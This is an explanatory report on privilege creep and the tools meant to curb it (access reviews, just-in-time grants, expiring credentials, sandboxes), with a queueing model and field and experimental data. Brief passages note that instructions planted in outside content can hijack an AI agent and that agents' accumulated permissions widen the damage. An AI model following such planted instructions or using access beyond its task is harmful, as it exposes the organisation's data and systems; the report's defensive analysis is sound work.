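# Access reviews, just-in-time privileges and expiring credentials: how well do they stop permissions from accumulating?

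## How do unneeded permissions build up, and what is meant to remove them?

Access control governs which people and programs may use which data and machines. Organisations grant permissions whenever someone joins, a project starts or new software needs to read a database, but they remove permissions much less reliably. People and programs therefore gradually accumulate more access than their work requires. Security practitioners call this privilege creep, and their usual remedies are access reviews, temporary privileges, expiring credentials and throwaway computing environments.

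The problem also matters to AI safety. Companies now give permissions to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan a task and carry it out by operating other software. If each agent keeps all the access it receives, agents could gain access to a large part of an organisation's systems without anyone having planned it. How serious this risk is depends a good deal on how well the remedies work.

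### Identities, entitlements and credentials

An identity is an account under which a person or a program acts in a computer system. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, used the word "principal" for the entity that receives authorisations, and called it the "unit of accountability". When software rather than a person uses the account, practitioners speak of a non-human identity. An entitlement is one permission held by one identity, such as a payroll clerk's right to read the salary database. (Gupta (2025), in *Optimizing Access Recertifications*, a guide for practitioners, uses the word for a whole set of permissions. The narrower sense makes it possible to count them.)

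A credential is what an identity presents to prove who it is or what it may do, such as a password, key, token or certificate. Sinclair and Smith's *Preventative Directions For Insider Threat Mitigation Via Access Control* (2008) distinguishes authentication, in which the user demonstrates possession of a credential, from authorisation, in which the system decides whether that credential is good enough for the access requested. Changing a clerk's password therefore doesn't remove the clerk's right to read salaries. If an administrator withdraws that right, the clerk can still use the password to reach everything else they are allowed to access.

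The field measures the build-up of permissions against the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder set it out in the first part of their paper, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, which says that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves investigators fewer programs to audit if someone misuses a privilege. An excess entitlement is one that its holder does not need for current work.

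Permissions are hard to keep current because jobs change. Saltzer and Schroeder thought it fairly easy to design a system that expresses who may do what at one moment, and much harder to design one that handles changes. In their example, an owner withdraws access to a file while somebody is using it. Letting the user finish may expose the contents, but cutting the user off may wreck the work. Three decades later, Sinclair and Smith found that researchers still tended to assume that an organisation had set up the correct permissions and kept them correct. The practitioners they spoke to in finance, health care and other industries told them that neither was true.

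### An employee and an agent

Maria, an invented employee, starts as an accounts clerk, moves to purchasing and then becomes a budget analyst. An invented AI agent at the same firm does three unrelated jobs in a week. Each permission in the table is reasonable when it is granted, and nobody ever revokes any of them.

| Stage | New entitlements | Held | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria, accounts clerk | read supplier records; enter invoices | 2 | 2 |
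| Maria covers for a sick colleague | approve payments | 3 | 3 |
| Maria, purchasing officer | add suppliers; place orders | 5 | 3 |
| Maria, budget analyst | read the ledger; read salary totals | 7 | 2 |
| Agent summarises complaints | read the support mailbox | 1 | 1 |
| Agent corrects customers' addresses | read customer records; change customer records | 3 | 2 |
| Agent tells customers of a delay | send mail in the firm's name | 4 | 2 |
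| Agent has no task | none | 4 | 0 |

Maria ends with seven entitlements, five of them excess. Their combination makes the problem worse, because she can now add a supplier, enter its invoice and approve the payment. No manager decided to give her all three abilities, which a careful firm divides among different people so that no one can steal alone.

Maria always has some job and so always needs some permissions, but an agent between tasks needs none, so any it still holds are excess. The agent's permissions are also risky in combination, because it reads mail from strangers, can open customer records and can write to the outside world. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) warn that material from a compromised outside service can carry instructions that an agent then follows, and that broad access to data makes the resulting leaks more likely.

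Cases like Maria's were already familiar when Guttman and Roback (1995) wrote *An Introduction to Computer Security*, a handbook for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which replaced it in 2017. The handbook's chapter on staff, *Personnel / User Issues*, covers both the sick colleague and the transfer, and advises removing permissions promptly in each case. It reports "many instances", without giving a count, of what it calls authorization creep, in which employees keep the rights of posts they have left.

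*Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management* (Bauer, Cranor and colleagues, 2009) cites a $7.2 billion trading loss that the French bank Société Générale reported in 2008. The employee responsible had moved from monitoring trades to making them. According to the paper, he used access rights that the bank had not removed, along with his knowledge of the monitoring.

### Why revoking lags behind granting

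If an administrator forgets to give Maria access to the ledger on her first morning as a budget analyst, she can't work, knows what is missing, and calls within the hour. If he instead forgets to withdraw her right to approve payments from her previous job, her work isn't interrupted, and she may not even know she still has that right.

Saltzer and Schroeder saw the same asymmetry in system design. They advised designers to start from no access and list the cases in which the system permits it, because a fault in such a system tends to block a legitimate request, and somebody soon notices. If a system lists only what it forbids, a fault tends to let a request through, which can go unnoticed in normal use. They were writing about design errors, but the point also applies to administrators.

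Shen, Shan and Zhou (2023) say in *Multiview* that users generally report being denied access but rarely notice or complain about having too much, though they offer this as background and did not measure it. In *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?*, Xu, Naing and colleagues (2017) studied how administrators responded to real cases of denied access. Shen and colleagues quote the 2017 paper's finding that 38.1% of the fixes introduced a security misconfiguration.

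In one example in *Multiview*, a volunteer needs to read a single year's applications on a web server. The administrator could write a new rule for that year's folder, but it is quicker to open the folder that holds every year or add her to the staff group. Either shortcut resolves her complaint but gives her more access than she needs.

Shen and colleagues also gave five real cases to 20 participants, 11 of them professionals and 9 graduate students. Without help, 44.0% of their fixes were insecure, compared with 2.0% when they used a tool that listed the possible fixes and the access each would allow. The sample is small and nearly half students, but the size of the drop suggests that much over-granting happens because people don't see the narrower option, and less of it because they don't care. People who request access also contribute to the excess. NIST observed that slow approvals lead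 them to ask for more than they need, to avoid a second wait.

No such complaint prompts an administrator to revoke access, and revoking it requires information that the administrator often lacks. Bauer and colleagues interviewed 13 people who managed access at five organisations, and found that the people who know who should have access are usually not the people who can change it. Six of the 13 described staff changes that nobody had told them about. One network administrator disabled accounts as soon as he heard that the holder had left, and then received complaints because the department had meant to let a newcomer use the old account. Several kept the emails in which others had requested changes, as proof in case they were blamed for a problem. An administrator in that position has more to fear from one wrong removal, which can be traced to him, than from leaving many unneeded entitlements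 in place. The study covered only universities and non-profit bodies, and mostly doors and keys rather than files, but there is no obvious reason why a commercial firm would find revoking access easier.

Some excess access is also deliberate. Sinclair and Smith heard of several medical institutions that let every logged-in clinician open any patient's record, because a wrong refusal could lead to a patient's death. They add that people with too little access share passwords and copy data elsewhere to get their work done, which creates excess access that the organisation can no longer see. Their evidence consists of anecdotes they could not attribute, because their informants were admitting to broken rules. Even so, a clean-up that removes too much access can defeat its own purpose.

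### An old test account at Microsoft

On 12 January 2024, Microsoft's security team detected intruders in the company's systems. Microsoft (2024) identified them as Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and UK governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, and said the attack began in late November 2023. The intruders got into an old account in a test environment and used its permissions to reach a very small percentage of corporate email accounts, including those of senior leaders and of cybersecurity and legal staff. They took some emails and attached documents.

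Microsoft gave a fuller account on 25 January in *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024). The intruders had also found an old test application with elevated access to the corporate environment, which let them reach the mailboxes.

The intruders got in because the test account lacked multifactor authentication, a second proof of identity beyond the password. Microsoft wrote that its present policy would enforce it if the same team set up such an environment today. The intruders could get from a test system to executives' mail because of the application's privileges. Microsoft called the account and the application "legacy" but did not explain why the application had kept such access, so "forgotten" is an interpretation. It is a natural one, and it fits Microsoft's advice to others to look harder at privileges that belong to identities no longer in use.

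### The ratchet argument

The argument is that AI agents' permissions build up through a ratchet, a process in which gains persist and losses are rare, so the total rises although nobody intends it to. An agent in the middle of a task asks for a permission it lacks, and whoever is in charge grants it because refusing would stop the work. When the task ends, the permission stays because it causes no trouble. The next task starts from a higher level, and the same happens with every other agent in the organisation. After enough tasks, the agents can together read, change and send a great deal, and a mistake by one of them, or an outsider who hijacks it, can affect everything that agent has gained access to. No agent has to want power for this to happen, unlike in the better-known worry that a capable system might seek power as a means to its goals. This is an argument, not an observed outcome.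 The evidence for its steps comes from human staff and the administrators who serve them, and the conclusion about agents is inferred from that. The ratchet depends on permissions outlasting their tasks, so if something reliably removes them when a task ends, the total need not keep rising.

### Four tools, and what each can limit

Organisations have four main ways to remove permissions or avoid leaving them behind. One is the access review, or recertification, in which a responsible person confirms or revokes each existing entitlement every few months or once a year. Gupta lists its best-known weakness, rubber-stamping, in which tired reviewers confirm entitlements without judging whether anyone needs them.

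Just-in-time access eliminates standing privileges, which a holder keeps whether or not they are in use. Instead, the holder requests a privilege when a task requires it, and the system automatically withdraws it after a limited time.

Scoped and expiring credentials have a built-in end date and a built-in scope, meaning the set of actions and resources that the credential covers. Some of the offices that Bauer and colleagues visited had a physical version, a visitor's badge that changes colour over time to show who has stayed too long.

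A disposable sandbox is an isolated computing environment that an operator creates for one task and then deletes. Zhang and colleagues propose something similar for agents. In their design, a lasting agent keeps the user's profile and hands each task to a short-lived agent, which receives only the data it needs and ends when the task is done.

These tools address how long access lasts, how broad it is, and what its holder has already done with it. The operator of the address-correcting agent, for example, can limit duration by making its right to change customer records expire at six o'clock, and can limit breadth by restricting that right to the address field of customers whose post was returned. The two limits are independent, and a short duration gives weak protection when access is broad, because software can copy a large database in minutes.

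Neither limit affects the records the agent altered before six, the copy it saved in a shared folder or the message it sent to a supplier. Deleting a sandbox removes only what the agent left inside it. Saltzer and Schroeder used the phrase "putting strings on information" for controlling information after its release, and in 1975 they found that few computer systems attempted this and that their mechanisms were incomplete.

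## What determines how many unneeded permissions remain?

The number of excess entitlements in an organisation depends on how fast new ones arise and how long each one lasts. A small model makes this relationship exact. The model is an illustration made for this report, not a published result, and most of its numbers are hypothetical.

*Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) defines a single access review as a step from one set of permissions to a smaller one. A review counts as an improvement if it lowers the share of excess permissions among those that remain without making the permissions less accurate overall, so revoking everything doesn't qualify. The model extends this definition over time, because an organisation repeats the review for years while new excess permissions keep arising.

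### A model of the stock

Suppose g entitlements become excess each month, as Maria's right to approve payments did when her sick colleague returned. The firm holds a review every T months, and reviewers remove each excess entitlement with probability q, the removal share. Assume for now that nothing else removes access and that q is the same for every entitlement at every review.

An entitlement can become excess at any point between two reviews, so it waits T/2 on average for the next one. Reviewers then need 1/q attempts on average to remove it, just as a die needs six throws on average to show a six. The first attempt comes after the initial wait, and each of the other 1/q − 1 attempts takes another T months:

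mean survival = T/2 + T(1/q − 1) = T(1/q − 1/2)

If 100 entitlements become excess each month and each survives for 18 months, the firm holds 1,800 of them on average. This multiplication is a standard result in queueing theory. It holds however irregularly the entitlements arrive, provided that the total has settled around a stable average. In general:

mean stock = gT(1/q − 1/2)

The table uses g = 100 a month.

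| Review | Removal share (q) | Mean survival | Mean stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 0.05 | 19.5 years | 23,400 |
| Yearly | 0.5 | 18 months | 1,800 |
| Yearly | 1 | 6 months | 600 |
| Quarterly | 0.05 | 4.9 years | 5,850 |
| Quarterly | 0.5 | 4.5 months | 450 |

The value of 0.05 is a rough estimate from field data. Reviewers at one large company revoked 1.2% of the entitlements they checked, while experts whom Baumer and colleagues interviewed estimated that 22.8% of entitlements in such organisations were excessive. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 0.05.

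When the removal share q is small, the stock of unneeded permissions is close to gT/q. Doubling q, halving the review interval T or halving g, the rate at which entitlements become excess, would each cut the stock by about half. When q is already high, raising it further reduces the stock by less. Even perfect reviewers leave an average of gT/2, because entitlements that become excess between reviews remain until the next one.

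The number of entitlements a firm revokes is a poor guide to how well its reviews work, because it doesn't show how many unneeded ones remain. Once the stock of unneeded entitlements has settled, removals must match arrivals, so each yearly review removes 1,200 on average, whatever the value of q. If q is 0.05, reviewers remove 1,200 of 24,000 and leave 22,800, while if q is 0.5, they remove 1,200 of 2,400 and leave 1,200.

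With weak reviews, the number of excess entitlements also takes decades to reach its settled level. A firm that started with no excess and reviewed yearly at q = 0.05 would hold about 5,160 excess entitlements just after its fifth review. Without reviews, it would hold 6,000.

### Expiry and renewal

Suppose instead that each grant lasts for a period L and then ends unless someone renews it. Let r be the probability that someone renews a grant its holder no longer needs. The end of each period then works like a review that removes the entitlement with probability 1 − r, so the same formula applies with L in place of T and 1 − r in place of q:

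mean stock = gL(1/(1 − r) − 1/2)

With g still at 100 a month and grants that last eight hours, there are about 0.5 excess entitlements on average if nobody renews a grant they don't need. If people renew unneeded grants 99% of the time, that average rises to about 109, and each excess entitlement lasts an average of about 33 days despite its eight-hour limit. If they always renew, the number of excess entitlements grows without limit.

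Automatic renewal therefore has the same effect as a rubber-stamped review. If people renew 95% of the one-year grants they no longer need, 23,400 excess entitlements remain, the same number as with a yearly review that removes 5% of unneeded entitlements. A shorter lifetime helps because it creates more occasions for access to end, but a high enough renewal rate cancels the gain.

Website certificates offer a rough real-world comparison for the case without renewal. A website proves its identity with a certificate and a matching secret key, and an outside party, such as a former owner of the site's address, may still hold a working key after its right to the address has ended. Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Stale TLS Certificates* that cutting the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days, the limit at the time, to 90 would reduce such access by 75%. With no renewal,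 the formula makes the stock proportional to the lifetime, which gives a reduction of 77%. The two figures may be close partly by luck, since 398 days was a maximum and some certificates had shorter lifetimes.

The comparison between reviews and short grants favors short grants because it holds g fixed, although short grants can raise it. Someone who needs a database once a week might hold one standing privilege for years, which becomes excess only once. With eight-hour grants, she receives about 50 a year, and each is excess from when she finishes until it expires. But even if g were a hundred times higher, at 10,000 a month, eight-hour grants without needless renewal would leave only about 55 excess entitlements at any time.

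An entitlement normally remains if its reviewer ignores it, whereas an expiring grant ends unless someone renews it. *Sustainable Compliance in Identity and Access Management* (Groll, 2025) describes a quarterly campaign in which reviewers left 3,461 of 71,464 decisions unmade. If 22.8% of those 3,461 entitlements were unneeded, revoking them all would have removed about 790 unneeded entitlements and about 2,670 that people needed. Pathlock, which sells access-review software, lets administrators automatically withdraw any access that reviewers haven't confirmed by the end of a campaign, which makes the review work like an expiry date.

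The default can also influence people who do decide. Baumer and colleagues asked 102 students to review 160 entitlements in an invented marketing department, half of them excess. Students revoked 77.2 on average when "remove" was already selected and 67.5 when nothing was. But the share of excess among the entitlements they kept did not differ significantly between the two groups, so the preselected answer made people revoke more without making them better at telling which entitlements were unneeded. A firm that raises q this way should therefore expect to lose some needed access as well.

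### Leavers and retired systems

Access can also end without a review. A firm should remove an employee's entitlements when the employee leaves, and nobody can use a permission on a system that the firm has shut down. Suppose these events remove an excess entitlement after five years on average if no review removes it first.

| Clean-up | Mean stock, reviews only | Mean stock with other removals |
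|---|---|---|
| No review | no limit | 6,000 |
| Yearly, q = 0.05 | 23,400 | about 4,800 |
| Quarterly, q = 0.05 | 5,850 | about 3,000 |
| Yearly, q = 0.5 | 1,800 | about 1,400 |

The figure of 23,400 is an upper estimate for a firm with ordinary staff turnover, because turnover alone would hold the number of unneeded permissions at 6,000. The weak yearly review would lower that by only about 1,200. Similarly, rubber-stamping or automatic renewal lets permissions accumulate without limit only if nothing else ever removes them.

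Staff turnover reduces unneeded permissions only if the people who manage access know who has left. In Groll's campaign, a manager marked two employees' permissions for removal because the manager knew they had left in the past month. Nobody had told a system administrator, who confirmed four other permissions belonging to the same two people. Software accounts, such as Microsoft's old test application, depend even more on someone paying attention, because there is no departure to prompt their removal.

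Some firms automate removal, so that a change in the staff records withdraws the old job's permissions. Permissions removed the day they stop being needed never add to the unneeded total, which lowers g in the model. ISACA's *Rethinking User Access Certifications*, from a professional association for IT auditors, argues that the more automated these processes are, the less a review is likely to add, and that the review may then cost more than it is worth. The formula supports this for the cases that automation handles. If it handled nine cases in ten, g would fall from 100 to 10 and even the weak yearly review would leave 2,340 unneeded permissions. But this automation responds to events such as a transfer or a resignation, so it may not remove permissions when a project ends without changing anyone's job.

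### More frequent reviews

The table of reviews suggests that a firm could cut its excess permissions by three quarters by reviewing quarterly instead of yearly, provided reviewers work as carefully each time. *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, an interview study by Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov, found that frequency was one of the difficulties of access reviews, along with scale and human error. Baumer and colleagues add that managers don't regard reviewing as their real job, and that an organisation may not finish one review before the next begins. They note that some organisations review quarterly where the rules require only a yearly review, hoping not to fail for lack of participation.

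If reviewers split a fixed amount of care across four reviews, so that q drops from 0.05 to 0.0125, the average stock is 23,850, slightly more than with the yearly review. Quarterly reviews reduce the stock as long as q stays above about 0.013, which is easy for a firm whose reviews are already poor. A firm with a good yearly review has more to lose. If its q is 0.5 with yearly reviews, q must stay above about 0.15 with quarterly reviews to reduce the stock.

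Reviewing more often need not take more time in total. Baumer and colleagues suggest dividing a large review into smaller ones held at different times, or reviewing only entitlements that have changed or have never been reviewed. Smaller reviews might raise q, but a firm that checks only changed entitlements will miss the most common kind of unneeded permission, which is one left unchanged after its holder's work changes.

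### Items that reviewers miss every time

The simple model assumes that each review has the same independent chance of removing an excess entitlement, so every one is eventually removed. Real reviewers may make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose they remove half of all new excess entitlements at the first yearly review, but keep the other half at every review because those look legitimate. The removal share for newly excess entitlements is 0.5, which would give a stable stock of 1,800 in the simple model. Here, the unrecognised half grows by 600 a year, reaching 6,000 after ten years.

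The measured share of excess entitlements that reviewers remove also falls, even though they are as careful as before. They remove 600 of 1,200 at the first review, 600 of 1,800 at the second and 600 of 12,000 (5%) at the nineteenth. A low removal share in an old organisation could therefore come from careless reviewers, or from years of accumulated entitlements that even careful reviewers don't recognise as excess. The results of a single review can't distinguish these explanations. More frequent reviews would help if reviewers miss entitlements at random, but not if they will never recognise them as excess.

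Reviewers are likely to repeat their mistakes. Baumer and colleagues report that many permissions have uninformative names and descriptions, and a reviewer who can't tell what a permission does at one review probably won't be able to at the next. Like administrators, reviewers have more to fear from a wrong removal than from a wrong confirmation. Baumer and colleagues point out that everyone who approved an unneeded entitlement earlier shares the blame for keeping it. Each approval therefore makes the next one safer for the reviewer. In the case of Groll's two leavers, the manager had information that the administrator lacked, which suggests a partial remedy. Having a different person review an entitlement is more likely to change the outcome than asking the same person again.

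### Entitlements that do more harm than others

In the model, the right to open a holiday calendar and the right to delete the customer database each count as one entitlement. A firm trying to reduce risk has good reason to treat them differently. KuppingerCole, a consultancy, recommends basing how often each permission is reviewed on its risk. Baumer and colleagues suggest preselecting approval for harmless items such as utility software, and removal for critical ones such as access to servers.

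Suppose that 10 of the 100 entitlements that become excess each month are dangerous. Under the weak yearly review, 2,340 of the 23,400 accumulated excess entitlements are dangerous. If the firm reviews only the dangerous ones quarterly, and carefully enough to remove half each time, their number falls to 45, but the total falls by only about a tenth, to roughly 21,100. A firm that judged the change by the total would miss most of the benefit.

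Reviewers who rate permissions one at a time can miss dangerous combinations. They could reasonably rate each of Maria's rights over suppliers, invoices and payments as low risk, even though the combination is dangerous.

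## How much do periodic access reviews remove, and what limits them?

The most detailed field data on access reviews come from a European telecoms company, where reviewers revoked about one entitlement in eighty. In an experiment, students who did a similar job caught about three quarters of the unneeded entitlements. The conditions in which managers do reviews probably explain much of the gap, but part of it may arise because little is known about how many of the company's entitlements were unneeded.

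### The steps of a review campaign

Organisations usually run reviews as campaigns with a start date and a deadline. The team that manages accounts first builds an inventory by exporting the accounts and permissions from each application and matching the accounts to names and jobs in the staff records. One line might read "Maria, budget analyst: approve payments". The audit firm Schellman advises companies to include every system relevant to the service they provide, and to list physical as well as computer access.

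The team then assigns each line to a reviewer, who may be the employee's manager, the owner of the application or a system administrator. Each knows only part of what the decision requires. Maria's manager knows she no longer covers for her sick colleague, but may not recognise the payment system's internal name for the right to approve payments. The system's administrator recognises the name but may not know that Maria has changed jobs.

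The reviewer marks each entitlement to be kept or removed. An administrator, or software connected to the application, then removes the rejected ones. The team records who decided what and when, so auditors can inspect the decisions.

### Who requires reviews, and how often

PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard for organisations that handle card data, sets the clearest deadline. Version 4, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, requires these organisations to review all user accounts and their privileges at least once every six months, including outside suppliers' accounts. They must deal with any inappropriate access, and management must acknowledge that the remaining access is appropriate. The six-monthly review was a recommendation until 31 March 2025 and is now mandatory.

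The standard sets no fixed review interval for accounts that software uses. Each organisation sets the frequency through its own risk analysis, under the requirement reproduced in Cloudaware's *All access by application and system accounts and related access privileges*. An AI agent's account would presumably fall under this looser rule.

US federal agencies use NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue of safeguards. Under its control on user privileges, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, an organisation must review privileges and reassign or remove them where necessary, but it chooses how often to review them and which classes of user to include. A related control, reproduced by Open Security Architecture, requires a review of accounts, also at an interval the organisation chooses.

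The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law on corporate financial reporting, requires managers to assess their company's internal controls, but it doesn't prescribe access reviews or an interval for them. Companies hold reviews partly to show their auditors a working control. Baumer and colleagues also name banking rules and HIPAA, the US law on health data, among the regulations that prompt these reviews. Schellman considers quarterly reviews best practice.

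Neither PCI DSS nor the NIST controls set a minimum for how much excess access reviewers must find, so a company may be able to satisfy an auditor even if its reviewers approve nearly everything.

### What reviewers revoked at a telecoms company

*Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling* (Groll, Kern and colleagues, 2021) analysed the quarterly campaign that Groll later included in his dissertation. The company had more than 15,000 employees and reviewed access regularly because regulations required it. Kern's dissertation on identity and access management, *Contributions to Data Quality in IAM* (2026), describes the company as a large telecommunications provider.

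The campaign covered 10,891 employees, 1,623 different permissions and 13 applications. The company divided the work among 855 reviewers.

| Outcome | Entitlements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 67,116 | 93.9% |
| Revoked | 887 | 1.2% |
| No decision | 3,461 | 4.8% |
| Total | 71,464 | |

The 1.2% rate is a share of all entitlements, including those people needed, so it isn't the share of excess entitlements removed. Nobody measured how many entitlements were excess at this company, so the removal share of about 5% used earlier for weak reviews relies on ten experts' estimate that 22.8% of entitlements are excess in medium and large organisations in general.

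The 5% figure is rough for several reasons. The experts were estimating from experience, and their answers varied, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points. One standard deviation either side of their average gives a removal share between about 4% and 7%. All ten worked in Germany, and the researchers found them through personal and professional contacts.

A larger uncertainty is whether the experts' average applies to this company. The company reviewed access every three months, so earlier reviews may already have removed much of the excess that reviewers could recognise. If only 5% of the listed entitlements were excess, reviewers removed about a quarter of the excess. If they removed three quarters of it, as the students did, only about 1.6% of the entitlements were excess. That seems low for a firm of this size, but the data don't rule it out.

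The calculation also assumes that every revocation was correct. If reviewers revoked some needed access by mistake, they removed less excess access than the calculation assumes, and the figure would be below 5%.

### What students caught in an experiment

The experiment that Baumer and colleagues ran on preselected answers also measured how much excess access people can find. Each of the 102 students managed three invented marketing teams, for graphic design, social media and events. A one-page description explained each team's work and the harm that excess or missing access could do. The students then judged the 160 entitlements, half of them excess, in a commercial review tool. The description gave enough information to judge every entitlement correctly with some thought.

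The researchers randomly assigned 34 students to each of three versions of the tool. One version had nothing preselected, another had "keep" preselected on every line, and the third had "remove" preselected on every line. The table's counts of excess entitlements caught and needed ones lost are calculated from the published averages.

| Preselected answer | Entitlements revoked | Excess caught, of 80 | Needed access lost, of 80 | Excess among those kept | Minutes |
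|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | about 60 | about 8 | 21.0% | 26 |
| Keep | 66.1 | about 59 | about 7 | 20.8% | 19 |
| Remove | 77.2 | about 64 | about 13 | 22.9% | 21 |

The students caught roughly three quarters of the unneeded entitlements in every version. The group with "remove" preselected made about ten extra revocations, split about equally between needed and unneeded entitlements. Part of the increase came from one student in that group who rejected everything.

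The paper's overall measure of quality is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of needed permissions that people hold and the share of unneeded permissions that they don't hold. The invented department started at 87.2%, because the second share also counts 232 unneeded permissions that nobody had granted. The students raised the score to 91.2% on average, and 99 of the 102 improved it.

The three groups differed significantly in the number of revocations (p = 0.039), in how mentally demanding students found the task (p = 0.049) and in their frustration (p = 0.038). Balanced accuracy and the error rates did not differ significantly. Students with a preselected answer finished sooner on average, but the researchers do not report a significant difference in time. With 34 students in each group, the study had only about a 60% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it could have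 missed a moderate influence on accuracy.

Two of the paper's four authors, Baumer and Kern, worked for Nexis, which sells the review software used in the experiment. Nexis also employed three of the telecoms study's four authors. These ties call for some caution, particularly about claims that a feature of the software helps. But the researchers reported that preselected answers did not improve accuracy, a result that does not help sell the software, and they published the students' decisions and their own analysis code.

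### Why managers might catch less than students

In the experiment, students, most with a background in business informatics and IT security, found most of the excess under favourable conditions. This doesn't show that the telecoms reviewers could have done the same with the information they had, and some of them may have known less about IT security. Half of all entitlements in the experiment were excessive, which made excess much easier to come across than it would be in a company where most access is correct.

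The number of decisions may explain some of what goes wrong in access reviews, but it can't explain all of it. Kern worked with a financial services company that had 7,344 users and 290,914 permissions across 662 applications, and no manager can know what all of these do. But reviewers in the telecoms campaign averaged only about 84 decisions each, roughly half as many as each student handled, though some reviewers must have had far more than the average.

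Missing information probably limits reviews more. Jaferian and colleagues concluded from interviews that a reviewer needs to know about the user, the user's job, their current access and how the access rules have changed over time. A list of names and permissions supplies little of this. The difficulties they identified were scale, frequency, human error, technical complexity and exceptional cases. Exceptional cases include staff who stand in for absent colleagues and people who need access briefly for training or a test. A reviewer who sees only the current permission can't tell whether the exception still applies.

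The doctoral thesis behind this work, Jaferian's *User-centered design of identity and access management systems*, draws on a field study of 19 security practitioners and a survey of 49. The researchers used this evidence to design AuthzMap, an interface that brings together the information people need to review access. They compared it with two commercial systems on seven tasks, with 340 participants according to the paper and 430 according to the thesis. AuthzMap made reviewing more efficient in five tasks, but it improved accuracy in only one and reduced it in another. The preselected answers in the later experiment similarly did more for speed than for accuracy.

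Unsure reviewers also have more to fear from wrongly revoking access than from wrongly approving it, and a manager who revokes access acts against a colleague's wishes. The students faced neither problem, which may be one reason they revoked so much more.

Even so, the students leaned towards keeping access. Those with no preselected answer kept 57.8% of the entitlements, when the correct share was 50%. Baumer and colleagues suggest status-quo bias, a preference for existing arrangements, because the instructions presented the entitlements as access that people currently had. This would also explain why preselecting "keep" barely changed the result, since students already leaned that way. The experiment didn't test this explanation, but a future one could present the same entitlements as new requests and see whether people approve fewer of them.

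Good information may not help if a reviewer doesn't try. One student approved every entitlement and another rejected every one. The six students who finished in six minutes or less averaged a balanced accuracy of 77.1%, well below the 87.2% they would have scored by changing nothing. Across all the students, however, taking longer was not associated with better decisions, so a company can't judge the quality of reviews by time alone. The students' ratings of their own performance were a better guide, with a correlation of about 0.6 to their accuracy. Asking reviewers how well they think they did would take little effort, though managers whose employer reads the answers may be less candid than anonymous students.

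Some organisations pressure reviewers in ways that are more likely to produce completed forms than good decisions. One expert told Baumer and colleagues that when a company required a written note with each decision, a reviewer entered question marks every time. Another mentioned threats to tell a reviewer's boss if the work wasn't done within 14 days. Reminder emails increased participation at one company, but staff elsewhere set up filters to hide them. The experts thought reminders could also lead people to decide quickly without the facts. When the organisation counts finished reviews and nobody checks the answers, the easiest way for a busy manager to meet the deadline is to approve access without checking it.

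The same experts rated how 13 ways of guiding reviewers would affect the known difficulties. They were optimistic about grouping related decisions, which would let a reviewer withdraw all of a former employee's permissions at once, for example, instead of considering dozens of lines separately. They also valued an approachable access team, because a manager who feels able to ask what a permission does is less likely to guess. Baumer and colleagues tested only the preselected answers, so the evidence for the other ideas is professional opinion.

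### Can software pick out the doubtful approvals?

Groll and colleagues built an algorithm that looks for wrong approvals after a review campaign. They borrowed the idea from crowd labelling, in which many people sort data such as photographs of galaxies, and organisers also need to find careless answers without knowing the right ones.

The software builds a model of each reviewer from that reviewer's past decisions. The model uses attributes of the employees and permissions to predict whether the reviewer would keep or remove an entitlement. To check one reviewer's approval, the software applies every other reviewer's model to the same case and takes a vote.

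An early version approved almost everything. Nearly all the decisions it had learned from were approvals, and many models had to judge cases unlike any their reviewer had seen. A model based on a marketing manager's decisions, for instance, had a vote on a software developer's access. The researchers therefore gave more weight to models whose reviewers had decided more cases with the same attributes:

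quality score = total weight of the models that predict "keep" ÷ total weight of all the models

If the models have a combined weight of 10 and those predicting "keep" account for 5.5, the score is 0.55. The researchers tested the algorithm on one large application with 36,181 decisions, of which 34,744 were approvals. It flagged the 33 approvals that scored below 0.6, and the researchers and the companies' experts agreed that 30 were wrong. Some reviewers had apparently pressed the wrong button or decided too hastily.

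That is a good hit rate, but the test doesn't show how many wrong approvals the algorithm missed. If 22.8% of the entitlements in that application were excess, reviewers left at least 7,800 excess entitlements in place, and the 30 confirmed errors were fewer than one in 250 of them. The researchers chose a strict threshold to give the experts a short list to check. A looser threshold would flag more approvals, probably with more false alarms.

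The algorithm learns what is normal from the reviewers themselves, and changing the threshold can't fix that limitation. It can find an approval that differs from what colleagues would have decided, but if every manager approves the same unneeded permission, the models trained on their decisions will reproduce the mistake. The method is therefore better suited to finding isolated mistakes than to correcting widespread rubber-stamping.

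Kern describes another source of information, the logs that record when people change jobs and when they gain or lose permissions. The access someone receives on joining is more likely to fit the job than the access they hold years later, after accumulating other permissions. At a pharmaceutical technology company with 35,559 digital identities, researchers used the logs to find rules linking job changes to the roles people gained or lost. They selected 20 rules that held in at least 95% of cases and found 1,157 role assignments that broke them. Company experts checked a selection of these assignments and confirmed that some were probably excessive, but didn't have time to establish how many. Using the logs avoids relying entirely on reviewers' opinions, but if a company has always failed to remove old access, that failure will look normal in its logs.

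Software can also check for some dangerous combinations of permissions without a manager judging each one. The financial services company in another of Kern's case studies sorted sensitive permissions and roles into 14 classes of duty, and listed 32 pairs of classes that nobody should hold together. The same policy needed 12,295 rules when written as pairs of individual permissions or roles. Such a check could catch Maria's ability to add a supplier and approve its payment, even if her reviewer thought each permission harmless. It would miss any unneeded permission that creates no forbidden combination.

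The preselected answers in the student experiment give some indication of what better recommendations could achieve. Baumer and colleagues compared decisions where the preselected answer was right with decisions where it was wrong. Students caught about 64 of the 80 excess entitlements when it was right and 59 when it was wrong (calculated from the paper's averages). They also withdrew about 7 needed entitlements when it was right and 13 when it was wrong. So even a correct answer on every line would have left about 16 excess entitlements in place.

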